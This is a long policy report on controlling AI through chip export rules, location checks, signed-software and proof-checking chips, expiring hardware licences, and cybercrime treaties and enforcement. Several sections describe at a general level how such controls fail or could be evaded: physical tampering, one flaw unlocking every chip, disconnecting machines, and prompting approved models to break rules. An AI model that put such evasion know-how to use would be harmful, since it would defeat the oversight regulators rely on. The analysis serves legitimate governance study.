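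According to The Decoder, the tool measures how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers, and doesn't use satellite positioning. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If a message and its reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way on average, so the chip is within 5 × 300 = 1,500 km of the server. Light in glass fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 km. A cautious regulator should use the larger figure, because radio links can be faster than fibre.

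Slow equipment or a winding route can only add delay, which makes a chip look farther away than it is. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one leaves its location uncertain. The island of Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds can't be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be up to 4,500 km away, a range that includes most of China. It could also be in Singapore on a bad connection, but its owner would have to prove that in some other way.

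The method is less useful near a border. A server in Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so it would need a reply within about a millisecond to show that a chip was on the Vietnamese side. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. The chip also has to sign its reply with its own secret key, so that another computer near the server can't reply for it.

Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip or what it was computing. A chip could stay in the right building in Malaysia while a company in Beijing used it remotely, so regulators need the rental rules as well. If the owner disconnects a chip, the check shows little more than that it has stopped replying. An inspector should visit when many chips stop replying at the same time.

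Tracking may also drive some customers away. China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked Nvidia whether its products contain backdoors. If buyers fear that an American company could do more than locate their chips, such as block certain software from running on them, they have a reason to buy Chinese chips instead.

### The chip bills in Congress

Several bills would turn these measures into law, and their supporters want them in the annual defence bill, which presidents seldom veto. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the main ones:

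- The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect that a prohibited user has them.
- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over export rules. Lau and colleagues report that an updated version would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines for China.
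- The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over rented computing. Nvidia supports legislation of this kind, which would make the November rule harder to challenge in court.

The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text. On 3 December Congress was still considering the chip measures, so neither the Chip Security Act nor the AI Overwatch Act had become law.

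The chip measures have a better chance of passing than before. After nearly 12 hours of questioning on 1 December, Huang accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to a congressman who was there. Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. Two days later Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI safety campaign group put the chance of at least a couple passing as high as 65%. But a year earlier, negotiators dropped a chip bill from the final defence bill after Huang met President Trump.

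### How a compute threshold wears away

Several laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate, because officials can count operations before anyone knows what a model can do. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the interim rule repealed it.

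As developers find better training methods, they need less compute to reach the same ability. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10²⁴, in three years. The amount would drop below even the European threshold after just over two years.

Published estimates of the rate vary. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated a fall of about 2.8-fold a year for language models, with a 95% range of roughly 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in early 2025, and a later Epoch AI estimate based on test scores was closer to sixfold. The table applies three of these rates to the 750 chips that a data centre can rent out without a licence, assuming they run at 40% of their top speed.

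| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Training time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | More than 10 years |
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Almost 2 years |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²⁴ | Nearly 5 months |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10²³ | 18 days |

So the rental limit that stops a Chinese company from training such a model today might not stop one in 2029. But the danger from small groups may be smaller than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale, and that progress for small models has been much slower than people assumed. An evader would also need the data and the methods, which leading companies increasingly keep secret.

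If legislators lowered the compute threshold every year, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow, it would soon cover many ordinary models. It would be better to use compute to decide whose models to test first, and then regulate any model that exceeds a set level of ability. Officials would still need another way to find small developers, because a company below the threshold has no reason to come forward.

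### Whom the controls slow down

Chip controls mainly slow projects that need thousands of chips in one place. Chinese companies have rented computing abroad, and buyers in China have paid smugglers' prices, which suggests they can't get enough good chips at home. But the controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind. AISI found that Chinese models lagged by four to seven months in hacking ability.

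North Korea is worse placed to acquire computing power. The money it is accused of stealing from Binance this autumn, less what the exchange recovered, would buy more than 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, but it would have to smuggle them in and find about 140 megawatts to run them in a country short of electricity. Chip controls probably do more to stop North Korea from training a frontier model than any law about models could.

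Controls on chips and computing power do almost nothing to stop criminals and small terrorist groups, who can rent a few chips, use stolen computers or pay to use somebody else's model. The hacker who broke into more than 100 websites this autumn didn't need to own any AI chips.

The strongest case against tighter controls, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, is that they help China's chip industry. Without Nvidia in China, Huawei has a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. The spread of those chips would also weaken US oversight, because Huawei will not tell Washington where they are. BIS has tried to limit their spread by warning that using them anywhere "risks violating" American rules, but it can't enforce that warning inside China.

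The argument is probably right about demand. But Nvidia already earns almost nothing from Chinese data centres, so Huawei has most of that advantage now, and Beijing would have a strong reason to support Huawei whatever Washington did. Letting Nvidia sell freely would immediately give Chinese developers more computing power, but it might not delay Huawei.

Huawei also needs factories that can mass-produce advanced chips, and those factories depend on foreign machines. Controls on the machines hold back the rival industry that chip controls encourage, so the Match Act is an important companion to the other bills. Beijing has denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The machine controls would work only if the Netherlands and Japan gave up sales, which Congress can press them to do but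 can't order.

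## Chips that refuse unapproved software

Export rules and location checks help a regulator learn who has a chip and roughly where it is, but not what it is running. In his July 2023 testimony, Russell suggested that the hardware check each program before running it. He called ordinary computers type-A machines, which run anything not known to be malicious. He would replace them with type-B machines, which run only software shown to be safe.

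A type-A machine will run an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has just removed, because no blacklist contains that copy yet. On a type-B machine, the evader would have to get the altered copy approved or bypass the chip's check. Russell thought a switch to type-B machines might be possible because only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He suggested that software companies could speed up the switch by releasing new versions that run only on type-B machines. That would give their customers a reason to switch, but not evaders who already have a working open model and don't need the new version.

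### Approval by signature

In the simpler version of the proposal, an authority signs approved software:

1. The developer submits a program, and the authority decides whether it is acceptable.
2. The authority computes a fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key.
3. The chipmaker builds a matching public key into every chip. The public key can confirm a signature but can't create one.
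4. Before running the file, the chip computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature. If the check fails, it refuses to run the file.

Russell noted that many internet browsers already make a similar check. A valid signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is safe. As Necula pointed out in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously.

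Signing is harder for AI because most of the danger is in the model's weights, which are data. The program that runs a language model is short and harmless by itself, so the chip would also have to check the weights. The weights change at every step of training, and nobody could sign each version. The authority would have to sign the training program and limit how much training it could do, or let licensed laboratories use unsigned weights on some chips.

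Many useful programs are designed to run other programs. If the authority signs an interpreter for Python, the language most AI researchers use, anyone can use that interpreter to run code the authority has never seen. If the authority refuses to sign such programs, the chips will be nearly useless for research.

### Software that carries a proof

Russell preferred a second version, in which the software comes with a proof of its own safety that the chip can check. He liked that this version needs no "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities". But someone would still have to decide what the proof must show, which is a large part of a licensing authority's power.

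The technique is called proof-carrying code. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used it to let an operating system run code from strangers. Suppose the system must ensure that a program writes only to its 100 memory boxes, numbered 0 to 99. The program takes a positive whole number from the user, divides it by 100, and writes to the box whose number is the remainder.

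1. The system publishes its rule that every write must go to a box from 0 to 99.
2. The programmer supplies a proof. Dividing a positive whole number by 100 always leaves a remainder from 0 to 99, so every write obeys the rule.
3. The system reads the code, works out what must be true for the code to obey the rule, and checks that each step of the proof follows.
4. If the proof passes, the system can run the program as often as it likes without checking again.

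Someone can't cheat by attaching a proof about a different program, because the system derives the statement to be proved from the code it received. If someone changes the 100 in the program to 200, the remainder can be as high as 199 and the old proof fails.

Necula and Lee tried this on four packet filters, small programs of 8 to 47 instructions that pick out network traffic. Their software took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. Checking a proof took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, so finding one took thousands of times longer.

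Finding a proof takes more work than checking one because it means choosing among many possible steps. If a proof has 20 steps and there are ten plausible choices at each, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Good software doesn't try them all, but it still has to search, while a checker only has to check the 20 steps it is given. The developer therefore does the hard work of finding the proof, and the chip needs only a small checker. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of code, short enough that a user who distrusted it could write their own.

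Necula doubted that his way of generating proofs would work for programs of realistic size. His rules also mostly covered how programs use memory, and a program that never writes outside its own memory can still print instructions for making a weapon.

### What could be proved about a neural network

A proof about a neural network needs a precise property and a stated range of inputs. If the property concerns what happens in the world, the proof also needs a mathematical description of the world. In 2017 researchers met these conditions for a set of experimental networks that advised aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network took five numbers as input, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The researchers proved, for example, that some of the networks would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

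Those networks had only 300 units each, and even they were hard to verify. A network with two units and an input x between 0 and 1 shows why. The first unit outputs x − 0.5 and the second outputs 0.5 − x, with negative values replaced by zero, and the network adds the two outputs. A quick method adds the maximum output of each unit, 0.5, and gives an upper bound of 1. The true maximum is 0.5, because the two units are never active (above zero) together. To find it, a verifier has to consider which units are active, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Better methods rule out most of these, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network.

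*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes an annual competition that tests verification tools on standard problems. One past problem used an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and the tools only had to determine whether small changes to a picture could change its label. A model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times larger. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large to verify usefully.

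Even with faster tools, engineers would still have to define the property they want to prove. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "never helps anyone make a biological weapon", which would have to cover every possible conversation and what each reader already knows. "Never sends its own weights over the network" is easier, because engineers can put the model inside a program that controls its connections and try to prove things about that program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this kind of partial guarantee, along with building systems from small verified parts and modelling how AI affects its environment, though such models remain hard to construct.

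*Affirmative safety* (2024) found few formal guarantees of safety for frontier systems. By late 2026, no frontier developer had announced a proof that its language model would never give dangerous help. A guarantee about probability would be easier to obtain, but it may miss rare events, according to the workshop report. Evaders will look for those events. If one conversation in a million goes wrong at random, someone who learns how to cause that failure can repeat it at will.

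### Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, and its critics

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) accept that language models are too messy to verify and conclude that most of the powerful systems in use should not be neural networks. Developers would train a network to discover a method, have AI rewrite the method as ordinary code with a proof, and run the code on chips that refuse to run anything else. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example. A network learned to add, an automated process turned what it had learned into Python code, and verification software proved that the code adds any numbers correctly.

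The case for this plan is that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. People don't need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a simple program can check the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would make many machines require proofs before they operate. A terrorist who wanted to release a virus would need a biology program to design it, data-centre chips to run the program, a DNA machine to make the virus and drones to spread it, and none of these would work without a proof of safety. The law would resemble drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce it automatically.

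They also argue that tests aren't enough against a clever attacker. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate the safety property. The logic is valid, but a proof may exist and be too long for anyone to find, so a failed search for one doesn't show that a system is dangerous. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that every sound verifier is limited, however much computing power it has, because individual cases can contain more information than its rules can capture. A type-B chip would then refuse some safe programs, which makes it less useful but doesn't let dangerous programs through.

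The more damaging criticism is that safety in the physical world is hard to prove, because harm to a human body has no exact definition the way addition does. *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that a proof of safety for DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what all of our own DNA does. A proof can use a simplified model of the world, but then somebody has to show that the model is accurate. Engineers used formal checking on part of the landing computer for NASA's Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021, but they had not proved that the rover would land safely.

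He also doubts that ordinary code can match neural networks at what networks do best. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that networks' strength is in learning, so code that captures what a network has learned should work just as well. They concede that extracting such code may require AI as capable as a person, and some researchers think that would come too late. If the approved code were noticeably worse, lawful companies would also have a reason to evade the rule.

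AI has become much better at finding proofs. As early as 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote machine-checked proofs for three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That helps with one difficult step, but people still have to specify what they want proved. The plan is most convincing for computer security, where the property to be proved is often clear, for example that nobody without a valid password can log in. Such proofs could protect model weights from thieves long before anyone can prove that a chatbot is safe.

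### Chips that count, report and expire

In January 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published a more modest proposal through the Center for a New American Security. Each AI chip would need a licence that expires, but wouldn't have to understand the software. Knight (2024) reports in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* that a government or an international regulator would issue the licences and could cut off training by refusing to renew them. Fist told him that a chip could also be set to deploy only models that had scored well enough on a safety test.

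A licence could expire after a set number of operations instead of a set number of days. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a licence for 10²¹ operations would last it about 29 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need 100,000 of these licences, and a regulator would notice that many requests.

In *Interim Report* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a more adaptable design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Their 2025 version has a separate processor that monitors what the AI chip does and a sealed enclosure that protects both. Regulators could update the rules after the chips were sold. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) lists limits on a training run's total operations and dataset size, as well as checks that don't reveal the owner's data.

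Hardware could also make ordinary testing more reliable. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* points out that a company may have to give an outside auditor its most valuable model, and the auditor still can't be sure the company deploys the same one. Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* describes cryptographic records that show which code and data produced a model.

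| Function | What the regulator gains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Count operations | Evidence that a training run stayed within its limit | Runs split among separate groups of chips; small models |
| Record the code and data | Knowledge of how a model was made | Whether the model is dangerous |
| Tie a test result to a model | Evidence that the model in use is the one that passed | Anything the test did not cover |
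| Require a fresh licence | A way to stop a chip from a distance | Chips whose owners have broken the lock |

Expiring licences would help most against smuggling, since a stolen or resold chip would stop working unless the new owner got a licence or broke the lock. They would do little to stop a criminal who rents a few licensed chips.

The memo's target was to have such chips by the end of 2025. A year later, no leading chipmaker sells an AI chip with the full set of guarantees. Nvidia's tracking tool is probably the closest thing in wide use, but it doesn't restrict what software the chips run.

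### How owners could tamper with the lock

A governable chip has to resist tampering by its owner, who can take their time opening it, whereas a bank's security chip protects its owner from outsiders. Designers would seal the chip in an enclosure with sensors for light, temperature or pressure, and have it erase its secret keys if the sensors detect an intrusion. Without the keys, it can't get a new licence. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes chips that would disable themselves if anybody modified them.

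Tegmark and Omohundro warn that if chips can self-destruct, anyone who can trigger their sensors can destroy them. Some chips would also destroy themselves by mistake. If this happened to one chip in 10,000 each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose ten a year, worth $300,000 at $30,000 each. That loss is tolerable, but an attacker who triggered the sensors in the whole building would destroy $3 billion of equipment.

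In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) wants the hardware to withstand physical, electromagnetic and cyber attacks. He cites a US military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017 as evidence that engineers can write software without exploitable bugs. Physical attacks are harder to rule out. In October 2025 American researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD server chips. They could then fake the evidence that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the server, but an evader who owns the server has that access.

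Whether an attack has to be repeated on each chip matters more than what it costs. If physically breaking the lock costs $5,000 a chip, a gang can unlock eight chips for $40,000, while a state would need $500 million to unlock 100,000. That would deter some states, and inspectors might notice so many opened enclosures. But if the attacker finds a flaw in the checking software that can be exploited on every chip, then after the first chip, unlocking the other 99,999 costs almost nothing.

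### Phones and game consoles

Millions of people already own something close to a type-B machine. iPhones normally run only software signed with Apple's permission, and makers of game consoles sign every game. Few owners run anything else. Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, resisted attempts to bypass this restriction for about a decade.

Other locks failed early. In 2010 hackers showed that Sony had reused the same number in PlayStation 3 signatures where it needed a new random one each time, which let them calculate the secret key. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the start-up code of the Nintendo Switch's Nvidia chip. The code was in permanent memory, so Nintendo couldn't repair the consoles it had already sold.

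Spyware gets onto iPhones through flaws in approved software, because the phone checks a program when it loads, and that check can't show what a malicious message will make the program do later. An approved language model has the same weakness, since a user can prompt it to break its rules after it has passed every check.

Console makers can also ban modified machines from their online services, which many players want, but an evader who trains a model in a private building needs no such service. A government that wanted a frontier model would also have far more to gain than people who break console security for fun or free games.

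### Old chips and foreign factories

Companies have already sold millions of AI chips without these locks. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip has a lock. After three years, the old chips would provide only an eighth of the total, even if none had worn out. But if the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, the old chips could by then do 27 times as much work at that level of ability, so the danger from them would grow despite their smaller share.

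A government could offer to exchange old chips for new ones, or require large data centres to register the old ones. Neither measure would reach the smuggled chips. Locks also can't cover every computer that runs AI. The worm built in Toronto needed only one graphics processor, and a rule that covered every such processor would put government checks into ordinary gaming computers.

A state with its own chip factories, such as China, can make chips without the lock and sell them to buyers who don't want a foreign government approving their software. The lock therefore depends on the same few factories and machine suppliers as the export rules.

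### Open copies that register themselves

Russell proposed in December 2023 that every open copy of a model should register itself and have a termination code that would let a regulator shut it down. He wanted regulators to be able to withdraw all copies of a system that behaved unacceptably, but the copies would be on other people's machines.

A file of weights can't contact a register by itself. The program that loads it could do so, but whoever has the weights can use another program. Judging by the WannaCry worm of 2017, people would probably do that. Copies of the worm looked for a certain web address before spreading, and most stopped when a researcher registered that address, but versions without the check appeared within days.

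Termination code therefore requires type-B chips, which refuse to run any loading program that lacks it. The regulator also has to decide whether a copy of the model keeps running when its machine is offline. If it does, an evader can avoid termination by disconnecting the machine, but if it doesn't, a clinic with a bad connection loses the model too. The register would also list everyone who uses an open model, including journalists who chose one to avoid identifying themselves.

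### Who holds the keys

A thief with the authority's signing key could approve any software. In 2022 hackers who broke into Nvidia stole two of its certificates for signing software, and criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia's. The certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted them in some cases. If the authority discovers a theft, it has to replace the key on every chip, and chips that never connect to a network won't get the replacement.

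The lawful holder of the key may be a greater danger. HotHardware mentions that a repressive government could shut down projects it disliked. In 2017 Apple removed many apps for getting round state censorship from its Chinese app store, because Chinese law required it. This worked because iPhone owners had no easy way to install the apps themselves. A government with similar control over AI chips could stop a newspaper's translation model as easily as a criminal's hacking agent. A chipmaker that held the key could charge developers for approval or keep out its competitors.

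In August 2025, Nvidia's security chief argued that kill switches and backdoors give hackers and hostile states a permanent weakness to exploit. Nvidia has a commercial reason to say so, but the Nintendo Switch shows that the concern is real.

Dividing the key reduces both dangers. Suppose five bodies in different countries each hold a key, and approval needs any three. If each key had an independent 5% chance of being stolen, a thief would have about a 0.1% chance of getting at least three, compared with 5% for a single key. No government could approve or block software alone. The same arrangement could govern shutdown orders and changes to the rules. Dalrymple's design would also deny regulators any hidden channel for surveillance, and outsiders would need to be able to inspect the hardware to confirm this.

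Three governments could still agree to block a fourth. A country that relied on these chips for its hospitals or its army would have to accept that risk or keep a stock of chips without the lock.

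## Catching and punishing criminals

No leading chipmaker yet sells AI chips that block a criminal's software, and every other safeguard fails to stop some people. When one of those people commits a crime, the police have to preserve the evidence, identify the offender, get records from abroad, make an arrest and recover the money.

### From a break-in to a name

In October 2026 South Korean police announced the country's first arrests in a large AI-assisted hacking case. They accuse seven people of breaking into about 90 organizations, including hospitals, universities and golf courses, and stealing 8.2 million records. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*, the break-ins began in September 2025, but the investigation began only in June 2026, when one victim complained. Police arrested six suspects between July and September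 and the alleged ringleader on 15 October. Prosecutors still have to prove the accusations.

Those nine months matter because companies routinely delete their logs, the records of who connected and when. Investigators who ask in June about a break-in the previous September may find nothing. Even the records Anthropic keeps for its Mythos models would be gone, since it keeps them for 30 days. A preservation order makes a company keep particular records while the police get legal authority to read them, but somebody has to report the crime before the records are deleted. Victims should also copy the affected machines before repairing them, since repairs can destroy evidence.

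The police then have to work out who carried out the attack. This is hard because an internet address only identifies a connection, and criminals usually work through computers they have rented or hacked. After an attack on Shinhan Bank on 28 September, Korean authorities found 19 attacking addresses in 12 countries, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police open formal AI bank hack probe*. Traces of Artex AI, a Chinese-language program for testing security, led some people to suspect China, but most experts said anybody could have used the program because it is open source.

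AI makes attribution harder in other ways. Investigators often compare malicious code with code from earlier attacks, but a popular model writes similar code for all its users, and an agent can change its methods from one victim to the next. Cheap attacks also use up police time, and the bank case alone occupies 28 investigators.

But criminals who use AI also leave new traces. The provider of a hosted model may hold the user's payment card, phone number, session times and instructions. The instructions are especially valuable because they record what the offender intended, which prosecutors usually have to prove. Someone running a downloaded model leaves no such record with a provider, but may leave one on a server, as the hacker behind this autumn's $5,000 campaign did. The Korean police used their own AI system to search the logs and say it helped them finish within four months.

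Investigators trace an account to a person by looking for moments when the offender had to collect money or deal with other people. One of the Korean suspects allegedly used Telegram to recruit people to phone the victims and press them to pay, and each recruit was someone who might talk to the police.

### Getting records from abroad

If the provider is in another country, the police traditionally send a request through both governments, which can take months. The Budapest Convention of 2001 was the first treaty meant to speed this up. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the European Union, drafted it, but countries outside Europe can join.

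Members must make it a crime to break into computers, intercept private data, damage data or systems, or supply tools for doing so. They must also criminalize computer forgery and fraud, child sexual abuse material, and commercial copyright piracy. Their police need powers to have data preserved quickly, demand it and seize it, and each country runs a contact point that answers urgent requests day and night. These rules apply whatever tool is used, so someone who breaks in with an AI agent commits the same offence as someone who types the commands.

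The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, repeats most of these offences and powers. It adds offences for grooming children and sharing intimate images without consent. It also lets governments request electronic evidence about any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

| Treaty | Support | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | 84 parties; 2 other states have signed | Since 2004 |
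| Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention | 52 signatures, 4 of them ratified | No, it needs 5 ratifications |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | 95 signatures, 3 of them ratified | No, it needs 40 ratifications and then 90 days |

The first figure combines two records. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime* shows that Seychelles and Kazakhstan have joined since. Only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam had ratified the UN treaty as of 20 October, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the EU have signed it, but the United States has not. Signing alone does not bind a country. Russia proposed the treaty and plans to start ratifying it by the end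 of the year, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026).

South Korea had joined neither treaty by late October, although its invitation to join the Budapest Convention is valid until February 2028. Its police were therefore tracing addresses in 12 countries without being able to use either treaty.

The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* would probably help most with AI cases. It would let investigators ask a foreign provider directly for a subscriber's details, without going through the provider's government. It would also let them set up joint investigations and get faster help in emergencies. Some governments dislike direct requests. A text from the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh mentions the aim of stopping Russian providers from answering them.

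Many countries also lack the powers to help. By December 2025, 134 states had laws against computer crime in line with the Budapest Convention, up from 70 in 2013, the Council of Europe reports. But only 54% of states had most of the specific powers needed to secure electronic evidence, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*.

### Objections to the UN text

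Human-rights groups fear that governments will use the UN Convention against their critics. Some countries punish criticism of the government with four years in prison or more, and they could ask other countries for a dissident's messages. EFF (2025), an American digital-rights group, objects that the treaty has no way to suspend a state that systematically ignores human rights. Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) urged states not to sign or ratify it, and pointed out that Vietnam was intensifying a crackdown on dissent as it hosted the signing.

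The treaty contains safeguards. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) notes that investigative powers must have supervision, clear limits and effective remedies. A government may also refuse a request if it has good reason to think the real purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. This protects a dissident whose messages are stored in Norway much better than one whose messages are stored in a country friendly to the persecutors. But repressive governments can already help each other without a treaty, so the main added danger is that officials in freer countries will approve requests without looking closely.

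Governments are already proposing a supplementary protocol to the untested UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that Russia wants to create an offence of using AI criminally, while China wants to punish people who intentionally spread false information with AI. China would also hold companies liable if they "knew or should have known" that criminals were using their advertising, payment or technical support. Providing an AI model might count as technical support.

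The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before they add offences. They are right, because the convention already covers crimes committed with AI. A ban on spreading false information would be easy to use against journalists, and it would do nothing about AI agents that hack.

### Arrest, extradition and money

A ransomware case shows how long the later steps take. In July 2021 the REvil gang locked the files of as many as 1,500 businesses through software made by the American company Kaseya. US investigators identified a Ukrainian, Yaroslav Vasinskyi, and Polish officers arrested him that October when he crossed the border. Poland extradited him in March 2022. In May 2024 a court in Texas sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $16 million.

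The authorities also charged a Russian, Yevgeniy Polyanin, over other REvil attacks. They seized $6.1 million from him but could not arrest him. Russia's constitution forbids the government to extradite its own citizens, and many other countries have similar rules. Even a willing government normally extradites people only for acts that are crimes under its own law, which is why a shared list of offences matters.

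Police can sometimes recover money without catching anyone. Most cryptocurrency payments are recorded on a public ledger, so investigators can follow them to an exchange that will freeze the money or a wallet whose key they can obtain. After the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid 75 bitcoins to extortionists in 2021, the FBI recovered almost 64 of them within about a month.

Authorities need to act quickly because thieves can move the money within minutes. In October 2026 eight countries and the EU signed a new Council of Europe protocol on criminal assets. According to UA.News' *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol* (2026), the protocol lets authorities freeze assets without warning the owner and, in some cases, confiscate them without a conviction. States must answer urgent requests within three days. Confiscation without a conviction is useful against someone sheltering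 in Russia, but innocent owners need a quick way to challenge it.

### How many offenders the police catch

The Council of Europe says that only "a very small share" of reported cybercrime leads to a prosecution or court decision. Third Way, an American think tank, estimated in 2018 that the US authorities took action against the attackers in about three of every 1,000 reported incidents, and perhaps one in 2,000 if unreported incidents are included. Most cybercriminals escape because nobody identifies or arrests them. Those whose cases reach an American federal court are likely to be convicted, since about nine in ten federal defendants, across all types of crime, plead guilty.

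Rates per incident can make the police look less effective than they are, because arresting one busy group can solve many cases. The seven Korean suspects, for example, account for about 90 break-ins. But cases are increasing fast. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches emergency response as AI-powered hacking surges* reports 1,019 reported leaks of personal data from January to October 2026, compared with 447 in all of 2025, though staff mistakes caused some of the leaks.

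Large operations produce arrests, but convictions of people who used AI are harder to find. One INTERPOL operation in Africa in 2026 led to 1,462 arrests and recovered more than $105 million, according to a notice that Anjum and Abdalla cite. In an early conviction in October 2024, a Tokyo court gave a 25-year-old man a suspended three-year sentence for creating malware with the help of generative AI.

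Shutting down criminal services has a mixed record. In February 2024 police from several countries seized 34 servers from LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. LockBit was back online within a week, but Britain's National Crime Agency later said the group's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%.

A Cambridge-led team studied websites that sell attacks meant to overload other sites, and found in 2019 that well-publicized court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. Closing a single service reduced attacks briefly. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined closures with arrests reduced them by about a third for at least ten weeks.

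Ransomware payments have also fallen. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024, and attributed part of the drop to police action. Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists, found that the share of its clients who paid fell from 85% in early 2019 to 25% at the end of 2024. Those figures predate cheap hacking agents, which let criminals threaten many more victims.

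More break-ins do not automatically bring in more money. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the Korean group allegedly used AI tools against 60 of its targets and demanded a total of 360 million won ($272,000) from 38 of its victims. Only one paid, and it paid $226, according to a broadcaster's report in Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt*. By contrast, KBS World's *Group Arrested on Suspicion of Stealing Personal Info*, which does not mention AI, describes an earlier ring that allegedly took about $28 million from 16 people by getting into their bank accounts.

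### Why certainty matters more than severity

Suppose an operator spends $5,000 on a campaign and expects to earn $200,000, for a profit of $195,000. To deter the operator, the expected punishment has to outweigh that profit. With a 1% chance of punishment, the penalty must be as bad for the operator as losing more than $19.5 million ($195,000 ÷ 0.01), but with a 30% chance, that threshold falls to $650,000.

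In this calculation, doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the penalty. In practice, the probability matters more because penalties have a limit. If the operator would pay $100,000 to avoid a year in prison, a 1% risk would require a sentence of 195 years, while a 30% risk would require six and a half. People also tend to care less about the twentieth year in prison than the first, and many assume that an unlikely punishment will never happen to them. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in 2013 and found much stronger support for the claim that a higher chance of being caught deters crime than for the claim that longer sentences do.

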